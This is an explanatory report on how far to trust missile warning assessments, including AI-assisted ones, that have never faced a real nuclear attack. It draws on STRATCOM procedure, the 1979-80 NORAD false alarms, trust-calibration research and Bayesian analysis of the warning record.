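# Calibrating trust in machine warning assessments that have never faced a real attack

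## What is a missile warning assessment, and what does it mean to trust one correctly?

A missile warning assessment is a judgment about whether a missile attack is under way. Officers base it on sensor data and whatever else they know at the time, and pass it to the leaders who would have to decide on a response. Satellites and radars also detect tests, space launches and missiles fired in other countries' wars, so officers have to decide what each launch means.

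The assessment is one product of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the people and systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in the American version, which grew piece by piece. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had developed a ballistic missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and the new radars could not detect it. In 1961 the US Air Force finished radars that could, and it added satellites in the 1970s.

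People usually learn how far to trust a machine by watching it succeed and fail at its job. Warning officers have never been able to do this with a real attack, because nobody has fired nuclear missiles at a country with a warning system. This problem is as old as the warning radars, but military planners are now considering artificial intelligence for parts of the work, and whoever receives its output will have to decide how much weight to give it.

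### From liftoff to the president

One detailed public description of American missile warning procedure is Instruction 534-16 from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear deterrence. STRATCOM issued the instruction, which covers missile warning and the detection of nuclear detonations, in September 2011 and released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through the instruction's 111 pages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Hayes cautions that STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction and modernised many of the procedures and computers it describes, but expects the basic design to have survived.

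A warning starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, within minutes of liftoff. The satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, so each keeps the same part of the Earth in view. They send their data to a control station at Buckley, in Colorado, where crews and computers turn it into event reports. The glow ends when the engines burn out, and ground-based radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the coasting missile through the middle of its flight. Computers use the track to work out where the missile will come down and how soon.

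Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like an engine plume to an infrared detector, but radar doesn't pick it up, so a single natural event is unlikely to cause a false detection in both. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a potential threat. The 2011 instruction, however, allowed a sensor system or its operator to release a notification as soon as some noise or a known satellite looked enough like a missile event. The two accounts probably describe different steps, with the first crew allowed to report a detection before it is confirmed and senior officers relying on confirmation to reach their conclusions.

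Confirmation also depends on both sensors having a view. STRATCOM rated each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covered at a given moment. The rating was green for 75 percent or more, yellow for at least 25 percent, and red for less, so a sensor type rated green could still leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered.

The reports then go to a correlation centre, which has to work out which of them concern the same object. Each message travels by both a fast path and a slower one built to survive an attack, so software deletes the late copy to avoid counting one missile twice. A staff element called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the event, determines the characteristics of any attack, and makes a recommendation to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command.

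The NORAD commander assesses only attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks on US forces and allies in their areas, and the STRATCOM commander makes the assessment if one of them cannot. The staff who prepared the recommendation also take part in national conferences, which bring the command centres together. In the 1980s these conferences rose in seriousness from routine missile display conferences to conferences that evaluated a possible threat, and then to the much rarer threat assessment conferences. At the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, senior officials review the data and check it against other sources. The result goes to the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Canadian government.

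STRATCOM divides the warning function into three roles. *Detection* means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. *Discrimination* means using features such as direction and location to identify which of those events threaten US interests. *Notification* means sending the results to the command centres by computer link or voice, including who, what, when and where. Each role has an adjustable rate of anomalous reports, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

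The document that admits these anomalies also requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous", which Hayes thinks is close to delusional because real-world information usually arrives degraded. Making a detector more sensitive helps it catch fainter plumes but also makes it report more glare. How sensitive to make it is a policy choice, and commanders have chosen differently in different places. For short-range missiles in a regional war, where troops may have only minutes to take cover, American commanders accept a greater likelihood of false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on the homeland, STRATCOM allows "little room for error". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear stability, reports that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack, while American officials worry more about false alarms.

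### Launch, threat, attack

An alarm can mean that someone launched a missile, that the missile threatens the homeland, or that an attack is under way, and each claim needs different evidence. None of STRATCOM's three roles is to decide whether the country is under attack. Discrimination comes closest, and it establishes about as much as geometry can show.

Heat and radar returns can establish whether a missile was launched, and its track can establish, within some margin, whether it is heading for North America. But a missile on a threatening course may not be part of an attack. It may be a test that has gone off course, or somebody may have fired it by accident or without authority. STRATCOM's definition of a missile threat includes all of these cases, since it covers any missile event that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces,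 allies or national security interests.

To decide whether a threat is an attack, someone has to judge intent, which requires different evidence: how many missiles there are, what they are aimed at, whether there is a crisis, and what the other government has been saying and doing. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) argues that AI software may detect launches well but still lack the political and military context an official would use to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

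Dual phenomenology does not help with this last step. When two sensors agree, it is far more likely that something is flying, but a stray test missile would also show up on both.

A display can present these claims as if they were one. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches that had not happened. The satellites had measured a flash of light, but the screen in front of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, showed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system rated its confidence at the highest level. Petrov put the odds of a real strike at about even and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the word "flash" would have served him better because it described what the satellites had measured. They think such wording would reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence or judgment.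 They acknowledge that the officer would then have to interpret the measurement under time pressure.

### Where software could enter

"AI" covers at least three sorts of program here, and they would enter the chain at different points.

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that early-warning systems rely on rule-based programs to identify a missile's launch and trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. In the simplest form, engineers set a heat threshold and describe a ballistic path, and the system raises an alert when the data meet both criteria. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access can read the rules and dispute them. But the program can only follow the rules engineers wrote, so it may mishandle cases they didn't foresee.

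Engineers train a machine-learning classifier by showing it many labelled tracks, and it adjusts its internal parameters until it can label new ones. The method suits detection and discrimination because there are plenty of real launches to learn from. In 2024, according to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software of this type for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. A classifier could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. But a classifier that had to label an event "attack" would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from. As Horowitz and colleagues observe of learning systems that look for signs of a coming strike, the most it could do from real data is indicate that something is outside the norm.

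Language models would be used later in the warning process. One could condense sensor reports, intelligence and diplomatic traffic into a paragraph for the people on the conference call, which is part of notification. It could also give an opinion about what the reports mean together, which would be assessment. Mishra and Reiner list monitoring diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of escalation as a use of language processing in NC3, and early warning as a possible application. A language model's summary deserves separate attention because it could report an attack in ordinary sentences, the form in which a leader is used to hearing that judgment from a person.

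### What is publicly known of American plans

Official statements have become more open about AI in NC3. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not directly mention it. In its 2025 posture statement to Congress, STRATCOM said it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. On a natural reading, "informing" includes warning, but the promise leaves open how heavily the human will rely on the machine.

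NORAD uses a data-fusion tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. It dates from 2021 or earlier, and Mishra and Reiner present it as an example of machine learning supporting early warning. More recently, Space Operations Command, the Space Force's operating arm, announced that a warning squadron at Buckley had accepted new mission data processing for satellites on 23 September 2025. The new processing is part of a ground system called FORGE. Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, describes FORGE as able to take in several kinds of data and analyse them so that operators get better information. This processing upgrade is not by itself evidence that FORGE uses machine learning.

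The most explicit recent plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Responses are due on 24 September 2026. DIU wants AI-based software that fuses video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a running account of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally two. Outputs must include "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance", and the software should be able to send alerts to an analyst, a human supervisor or a fully automated workflow.

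Agahi cites this project in a discussion of nuclear warning. DIU describes it more broadly as software for space and missile threats, and Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported it as a missile-defence story. Its use in nuclear warning is therefore an inference. It is reasonable to keep in mind because the upgraded early-warning radars already serve both missile warning and missile defence, so better software for one would be close to the data for the other. The same inference applies to Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system. In Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, senior US military leaders give AI a key role in its command and control.

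Outside observers disagree about how far AI has been integrated into NC3. Saltini and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. They cite STRATCOM's statements and partnerships between AI companies and the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. These partnerships involve using OpenAI's models for research at the laboratories and evaluating one of Anthropic's models for its performance and risks in the nuclear domain. They are weak evidence about warning, since testing a model on research problems is very different from using one on a watch floor. By contrast, experts interviewed by War on the Rocks in 2026 judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though projects such as cybersecurity for NC3 continued. Public evidence indicates that rule-based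 automation and data fusion are in use and that classifiers for missile tracks have been in development. A language model in the nuclear warning chain remains a possibility that analysts discuss.

Much of the diplomacy has concerned the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this focus overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI used throughout the nuclear enterprise may create false confidence in the information leaders see. A president could keep full control of the decision and still base it on an assessment that deserved less trust than it got.

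### Trust that fits the machine

Since the 1980s, human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has had a vocabulary for discussing how much trust an assessment deserves. In *Trust Between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids*, Bonnie Muir (1987) applied theories of trust between people to people using automated advice. Muir argued that users have to *calibrate* their trust, which means setting it to match how trustworthy the machine is. Users who trust the machine too much follow bad advice, and those who trust it too little ignore good advice.

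Muir also borrowed an idea from research on couples, that trust is based first on predictability, then on a sense of the other's dependability, and finally on faith, which goes beyond the available evidence to situations the couple has not yet faced. An officer who trusts a system to recognise a nuclear attack relies on faith from the start, because the system has never faced a real one.

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) provided what became the field's standard definitions. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. It can also be more or less *specific*, since a person may trust a machine as a whole, or trust one of its functions and doubt another. Calibrated trust in a warning system therefore depends on how reliable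 the system is at a particular task. An officer could have excellent grounds for trusting it to report launches but hardly any for trusting it to determine whether we are under attack.

Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past reliability. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that purpose.

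There is plenty of evidence about performance in detecting launches. Crews at Buckley see between six and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, according to Hayes, and a day of regional war can bring hundreds, so they get constant practice and feedback. There is no such evidence for nuclear attacks. Understanding the process can make up for some of the missing performance evidence, and users might manage this with a written rule about heat and trajectory. They will find it harder with a neural network, whose working is spread over millions of numbers or more. Purpose also matters and is easy to overlook. Software built to discard false tracks may do that very well, but an officer who treats its lack of output about a track as evidence of peaceful intent is using it for something it wasn't designed to do.

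Calibrated trust is different from calibrated probabilities, and either can exist without the other. A system's probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibrated trust is a relation between a person and the system. Suppose a program marks certain tracks as "90 percent likely to be a missile" and only 60 percent of them turn out to be missiles. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, but an officer who has noticed this and reads its 90 percent as 60 percent has well-calibrated trust in it.

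Calibrated probabilities are not enough to make a system useful. If one launch in 200 threatens North America, a program that gives every launch a 0.5 percent chance of being a threat is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone distinguish the threatening launches from the rest.

Both kinds of calibration need cases to check against. For example, DIU asks for confidence scores. When software puts 90 percent on "this is a missile", engineers can collect a few hundred such verdicts and count how many were right. If it ever put 90 percent on "this is an attack", they couldn't check the score this way, because the software has never faced a real attack.

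Trust in an alarm system also has two sides. Joachim Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, distinguished *compliance*, which is acting as though there is danger when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is acting as though there is none when it stays quiet. Everyday usage calls both of them reliance. A crew can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, officers who have sat through many false alarms may dismiss the next one but still assume that silence means there is no attack. Compliance makes sense when alarms are seldom false, while reliance makes sense when the system seldom misses a real attack. No crew has been able to observe how often the system would miss one, because it has never faced a real attack.

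In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues discussed these difficulties together for a related kind of tool, software that would use signs such as military movements to warn leaders of a pre-emptive nuclear strike before any missile flew. They wrote that "there is zero actual data" on what the reliable signs would be. Analysts writing the software's rules would be guessing, and a learning system would have too little to learn from. The signs can also mislead, since a country preparing to strike first can look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to retaliate.

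Software that detects launches can be checked against many real cases, because launches are common. But a system's claim that an attack is under way has never been tested by a real attack. As Horowitz and colleagues concluded, leaders will therefore not have enough data about how the system performs in a crisis to calibrate their trust in it. Horowitz and colleagues expected good performance in peacetime to make matters worse, because leaders who had watched a system get ordinary days right could come to believe its warning of an attack with little data to support the belief.

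## What has the warning system's record shown so far?

Much of the public record of how American crews have handled possible attacks comes from a 1980 Senate investigation. In June of that year, warning displays twice showed Soviet missiles that did not exist, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to find out why. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains both alarms and counts how often the command posts had met to judge a possible attack since the start of 1979.

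### Counting the conferences

Duty officers at the four main command posts first hold a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander judges that a threat is possible, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, join a threat assessment conference, and steps begin to help bombers and command aircraft survive a strike. If the threat persists, a missile attack conference follows, which includes the president.

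In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. Over the same eighteen months there were four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

Most of the conferences had nothing to do with a suspected attack, so these numbers can't be added up to give a total of false alarms. The satellites compare each heat source with the signatures of known Soviet missiles, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Crews also held routine conferences after moving or reconfiguring a sensor, because the change might produce odd data. The 147 evaluations of possible threats, about two a week, are a better guide to how often officers had to ask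 whether something was coming towards North America.

The counts also omit false warning messages that computers and communications equipment sometimes produced with no outside cause. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

### The four threat assessment conferences

Early on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. The Pentagon's command center telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" an impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have brought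 in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Odom found it chilling that NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system while four or five minutes remained. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and that object too had been falling out of orbit. There was good reason to be confident that the radars had detected something, but at Mount Hebo "high confidence" referred to a much less well-supported claim, that someone had launched a missile.

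The alarm of 9 November 1979 began when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that test software had passed into the regular warning display and that NORAD could not later reproduce the failure. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

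Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that a repeat was no longer possible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the system as real data on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the computer at a radar site still undergoing checks matched a simulated target to a real one on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. Staff recognised both errors at once. They had received 72 hours' notice of the second test, so the warning part of Brown's rule worked even though the data got through. Neither incident went beyond a missile display conference, so neither is among the four.

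Real launches set off the March 1980 conference, when Soviet forces fired submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training. Early tracking data give a range of places where a missile might land, called a threat fan, and one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended five minutes later, when officers determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the president's emergency command aircraft had started to roll. Odom mentions two missiles and Hart and Goldwater four, but they agree that the sensors correctly detected a launch and that the early estimate of its destination was too broad.

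The fourth alarm, on 3 June 1980, came from a failed computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that assembled them, and its failure randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. At 2:26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

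The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's display rose to 2,020 missiles after six minutes and the Pentagon's showed its first 200 after twelve. Shortly afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already. NORAD's screen got its data by another route and never showed any of this, so its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

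The same fault had put 2,020 missiles on SAC's display for six seconds on 28 May. It returned on 6 June while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. SAC crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference.

### How staff recognised the false data

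Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every command post had rejected the data of 3 June within minutes, for three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles. The numbers on the displays did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce. The displays at different command posts also showed very different attacks, which could not all be real.

The last two clues were available because the fault was random. In November, by contrast, the false data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a display with the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, unlike the false warnings operators had seen before. The same picture appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, so comparing screens would not have exposed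 it. Staff could still check the display against the radars, which were working normally and had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles shown at NORAD.

In both cases the false data had entered the system after the sensors, and staff caught it by checking the sensors themselves. This is good evidence that crews can recognise that kind of fault. It is weaker evidence that they can recognise when a sensor has misread a real object, as the Mount Hebo radar did. In that case the duty officer knew that the other radars had reported nothing and that the predicted time of impact was passing. Waiting for the impact reliably shows whether a warning is true, but by then the warning is no longer useful.

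Hart and Goldwater thought that the people involved had done well in June and concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. But they noticed "an air of confusion" after staff had decided that the data were false and everyone was looking for the source. They were less sure that the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, and they had no incident from which to judge. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

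### How quickly NORAD decided in November 1979

The Senate report gives the November alarm one line without the timing, and other documents differ on it. The earliest detailed account is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos that passed Brown's explanation to Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and had properly begun to alert others. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute, and inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD about as quickly. The threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

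NORAD's own officers described more certainty. In December 1979 they briefed Senator Hart, who asked why nobody had told the president. According to the National Security Archive, they answered that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data entered the live system for three minutes, and that NORAD took eight minutes to state its confidence that no attack was under way. If Brown and the Foundation timed the same judgment from the same moment, one of them is wrong. But they may have timed different events, since a conference can agree on a conclusion before NORAD formally issues it.

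Most likely, NORAD's staff began to doubt the display after about a minute and took between five and eight minutes to say so officially. It is harder to establish how strongly they doubted it in the meantime. The officers who briefed Hart had a reason to stress early doubts, because those doubts justified leaving the president asleep. Brown also wanted to reassure Carter, and told him that the episode was encouraging on the whole. But Brown's account of the first minute is less flattering than the officers' account, which makes it more believable.

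Any doubts NORAD had were slow to reach the White House. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, writes in his memoirs that Odom first told Brzezinski of about 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story second-hand and repeated the mistaken explanation about exercise tapes, so his exact numbers may be wrong.

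In a real attack, a difference of a few minutes in when the judgment came would have mattered. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, modelled a submarine-launched missile that lands 12 minutes after launch. If a launch order takes three minutes to carry out, a president who wants to fire before impact must decide within nine minutes of the missile's launch. The president would then have three minutes to decide if the judgment came at six minutes, but only one if it came at eight.

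### Where the public count stops

Marsh also obtained yearly figures from NORAD that begin before the Senate report's and end after them.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
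| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years, but the system's mistakes may not have risen as much. According to Marsh, more sensitive sensors had come into use, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The count of zero threat assessment conferences after 1980 is also hard to interpret, because NORAD had changed its procedure. If a sensor site did not confirm a launch, the commander would now probably look for a fault before calling such a conference. There may have been fewer serious errors, or staff may just have been resolving them at a lower level.

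Marsh describes all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms in which the sensor site had no indication of a launch. This can't be right for March 1980, when Soviet missiles were in the air, and it doesn't fit Mount Hebo, where the radar itself produced the report. The six include misread objects, real launches and computer faults, so they are not a count of one type of failure.

Congress's auditors at the GAO testified in 1985 that NORAD had worked on the causes of its false reports but that "the false events have not stopped" (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically.

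The yearly series ends in 1983. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) still had to rely on the figures for 1977 to 1983 in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, and described the public data as limited. They knew of no American missile attack conference ever being held. There appears to be no official public count for any later year, so outsiders cannot tell how often today's satellites and software raise a possible threat. Outsiders have even less data on other countries, mostly single incidents such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and Russia's reaction to a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

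The American figures also come from years without a direct nuclear crisis, and the rules for judging an alarm could change in one. Barrett and colleagues explain that NORAD normally reported high confidence only when separate sensor systems confirmed a launch. Citing Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, they describe a different rule for periods of high tension. NORAD then in effect gave intelligence about the adversary's intentions the same weight as the satellites or the radars, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, a false alarm from one type of sensor could therefore produce a high-confidence report. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. These were Cold War rules and may have changed since. But an error that staff dismissed on an ordinary night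 in 1980 might have counted as confirmation in a crisis, and the conference figures include no example of such a case.

### Real launches

The record so far is one of false alarms, but the sensors have also detected many real missiles. Hayes gives six missiles as the minimum for a quiet shift at Buckley. Even if six were the total for a whole day, that would be more than 2,000 a year.

Many of these launches are tests, which let the crews check their predictions. Marsh describes the routine in the 1980s. Intelligence staff usually told the NORAD commander that a test was coming, but the warning system handled it like any other launch, detecting the missile, calculating where it would land and passing the result on. Officers kept following the flight even after recognising it as a test. When the missile came down, usually in the ocean, they could compare the location with the prediction. Space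 launches exercise the warning satellites in much the same way, because their rockets also produce hot plumes.

This is good evidence about detecting launches and predicting where single missiles will land, but weaker evidence about a large attack, because tests seldom involve many missiles at once. Marsh reported that four or five missiles could look like 30 when there was debris around them, and that the display could show one launch as two if a satellite and a radar gave different locations for it. A leader who wanted to know the size of an attack would depend on crews who had seldom practised counting large numbers of real missiles.

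American crews have warned of real missile attacks in wartime. During the 1991 Gulf War, American satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles, and crews sent warnings to troops and civilians in Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iranian missile attacks, the latest in 2026, have added many more cases.

However, they gave those warnings under the regional policy of accepting more false reports in exchange for speed, which the STRATCOM instruction calls "assured" warning. Hayes reports that under its rules, a message must include the estimated time to impact and the place or area at risk, and crews send corrections as better data come in. This tradeoff makes sense when a false report sends soldiers to a shelter for a few minutes and a late one can kill them.

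The system's record in regional wars cannot by itself show how well it would warn of an attack on the homeland. The number of false reports in a regional war reflects how much error commanders chose to accept, and they would accept far less in a warning to the president. Hostile intent is also easier to judge during a war. Once Iran has begun firing at a base, crews don't need software to tell them that the next missile is hostile. An officer who sees a single launch in peacetime has to judge what the other government intends, and regional wars provide the least practice in that part of the assessment.

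An alarm can indicate three things, and the table shows the true cases of each. For a threat to the homeland, it includes only missiles heading for North America.

| Claim | True cases on the public record | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has launched a missile | Thousands | Tests and theatre missiles, including Iraqi Scuds in 1991 and Iranian attacks up to 2026. Space launches add further practice in detecting rockets. |
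| The missile threatens the homeland | None known | Crews evaluated 999 possible threats between 1977 and 1983. In March 1980 the threat fan of a real Soviet missile reached North America, but the missile landed in Kamchatka. Theatre missiles have threatened US forces and allies many times. |
| A nuclear attack is under way | None | Simulated data and a failed chip have produced the appearance of one. The real missile attacks that crews have warned of were conventional and took place in regional wars. |

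## What can be inferred from a record that contains no attack?

On any day there is either an attack or no attack, and the warning system either reports one or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of days with each outcome from 1977 to 1983, the years that NORAD's public figures cover. It counts each threat assessment conference as an alarm and assumes that the six conferences took place on different days.

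| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 0 (hits) | 6 (false alarms) |
| No alarm | 0 (misses) | 2,550 (quiet days) |

The right-hand column gives a false-alarm rate of about one every 426 days, from six false alarms in 2,556 days without an attack. The hit rate has to come from the other column, because it is the number of hits divided by the number of attacks. Both numbers are zero, so the hit rate is undefined, and every value from 0 to 1 fits the record equally well.

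More years without an attack would add only to the right-hand column. A disconnected warning system would have had a better record than NORAD's over these seven years, with no false alarms and no known misses.

The missing cases also affect how people adjust the system. Marsh drew a similar table, with the president's decision to retaliate in place of the alarm, and argued that reducing one type of error increases the other. This is true for a given set of sensors, though better sensors can reduce both. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, proposed a way to calculate both the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond, under four policies on when to launch. A reliability model can estimate both from assumptions about the parts of the system, but without an attack, the people who run the system get feedback only on the first.

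Hart and Goldwater describe a change of this type. Before June 1980, the duty officer at SAC alerted the bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare data received directly from the sensors with data from NORAD. This should have prevented some false alerts, and the record would show the improvement. It might also have delayed the bombers in a real attack, but a count of peacetime alarms could not show that. People who correct only the errors they can see may gradually make a system too likely to miss an attack. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but without a real attack there would be none even if it had.

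### How far an alarm should shift belief

An officer who hears an alarm needs to know how likely an attack is now that the alarm has sounded. Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate answers this alone. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior probability, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99:

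*odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. This limits how much an alarm can raise the odds of an attack, even when nobody knows how the system would perform in a real one. With one false alarm in 426 days, an alarm can multiply the odds by at most 426. The limit is far lower, about 2.6, for news of a NORAD conference on a possible threat, because NORAD held these on an average of about two days in every five.

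When an alarm sounds, a real attack is probably under way only if real attacks are more common than false alarms on similar days. This is true even for a detector that never misses an attack.

Suppose a hypothetical system raises a false alarm once in ten years, or on 1 day in 3,650, and would report 90 percent of real attacks. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.9 × 3,650, or 3,285. If the prior probability of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm raises the odds to about 0.033 to 1, a probability of about 3 percent. If the prior in a severe crisis is 1 in 100 for each day, the same alarm raises the odds to about 33 to 1, or 97 percent.

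| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of attack after an alarm, ordinary day | Probability of attack after an alarm, crisis |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 1 day in 3,650 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1 day in 3,650 | 2% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1 day in 36.5 | 0.03% | 25% |

The result would be essentially the same if we counted by the hour instead of by the day, because the prior and the false-alarm rate would both be 24 times smaller.

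Cutting the hit rate from 0.9 to 0.5 barely changes what an officer should believe after an alarm. Someone who knows nothing about the hit rate, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would use the average, which is 0.5. Not knowing the hit rate therefore does little harm here. But if the false-alarm rate is a hundred times higher in a crisis, the probability of an attack after an alarm falls from 97 percent to 25 percent. The hit rate would have to fall below 1 percent to lower the probability that much. That might happen in an attack that began by blinding the sensors, but it would be surprising in one the system was built to detect.

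The hit rate matters much more when the system stays quiet than when it raises an alarm, because the risk after an alarm depends mainly on the prior and on the false-alarm rate in a crisis. Silence multiplies the odds of an attack by roughly the share of attacks that the system would miss. In the crisis example, a quiet day lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent if the hit rate is 0.9, but only to 0.5 percent if it is 0.5. The record gives no reason to prefer either hit rate, so an officer who relies on silence depends on a number that nobody has measured.

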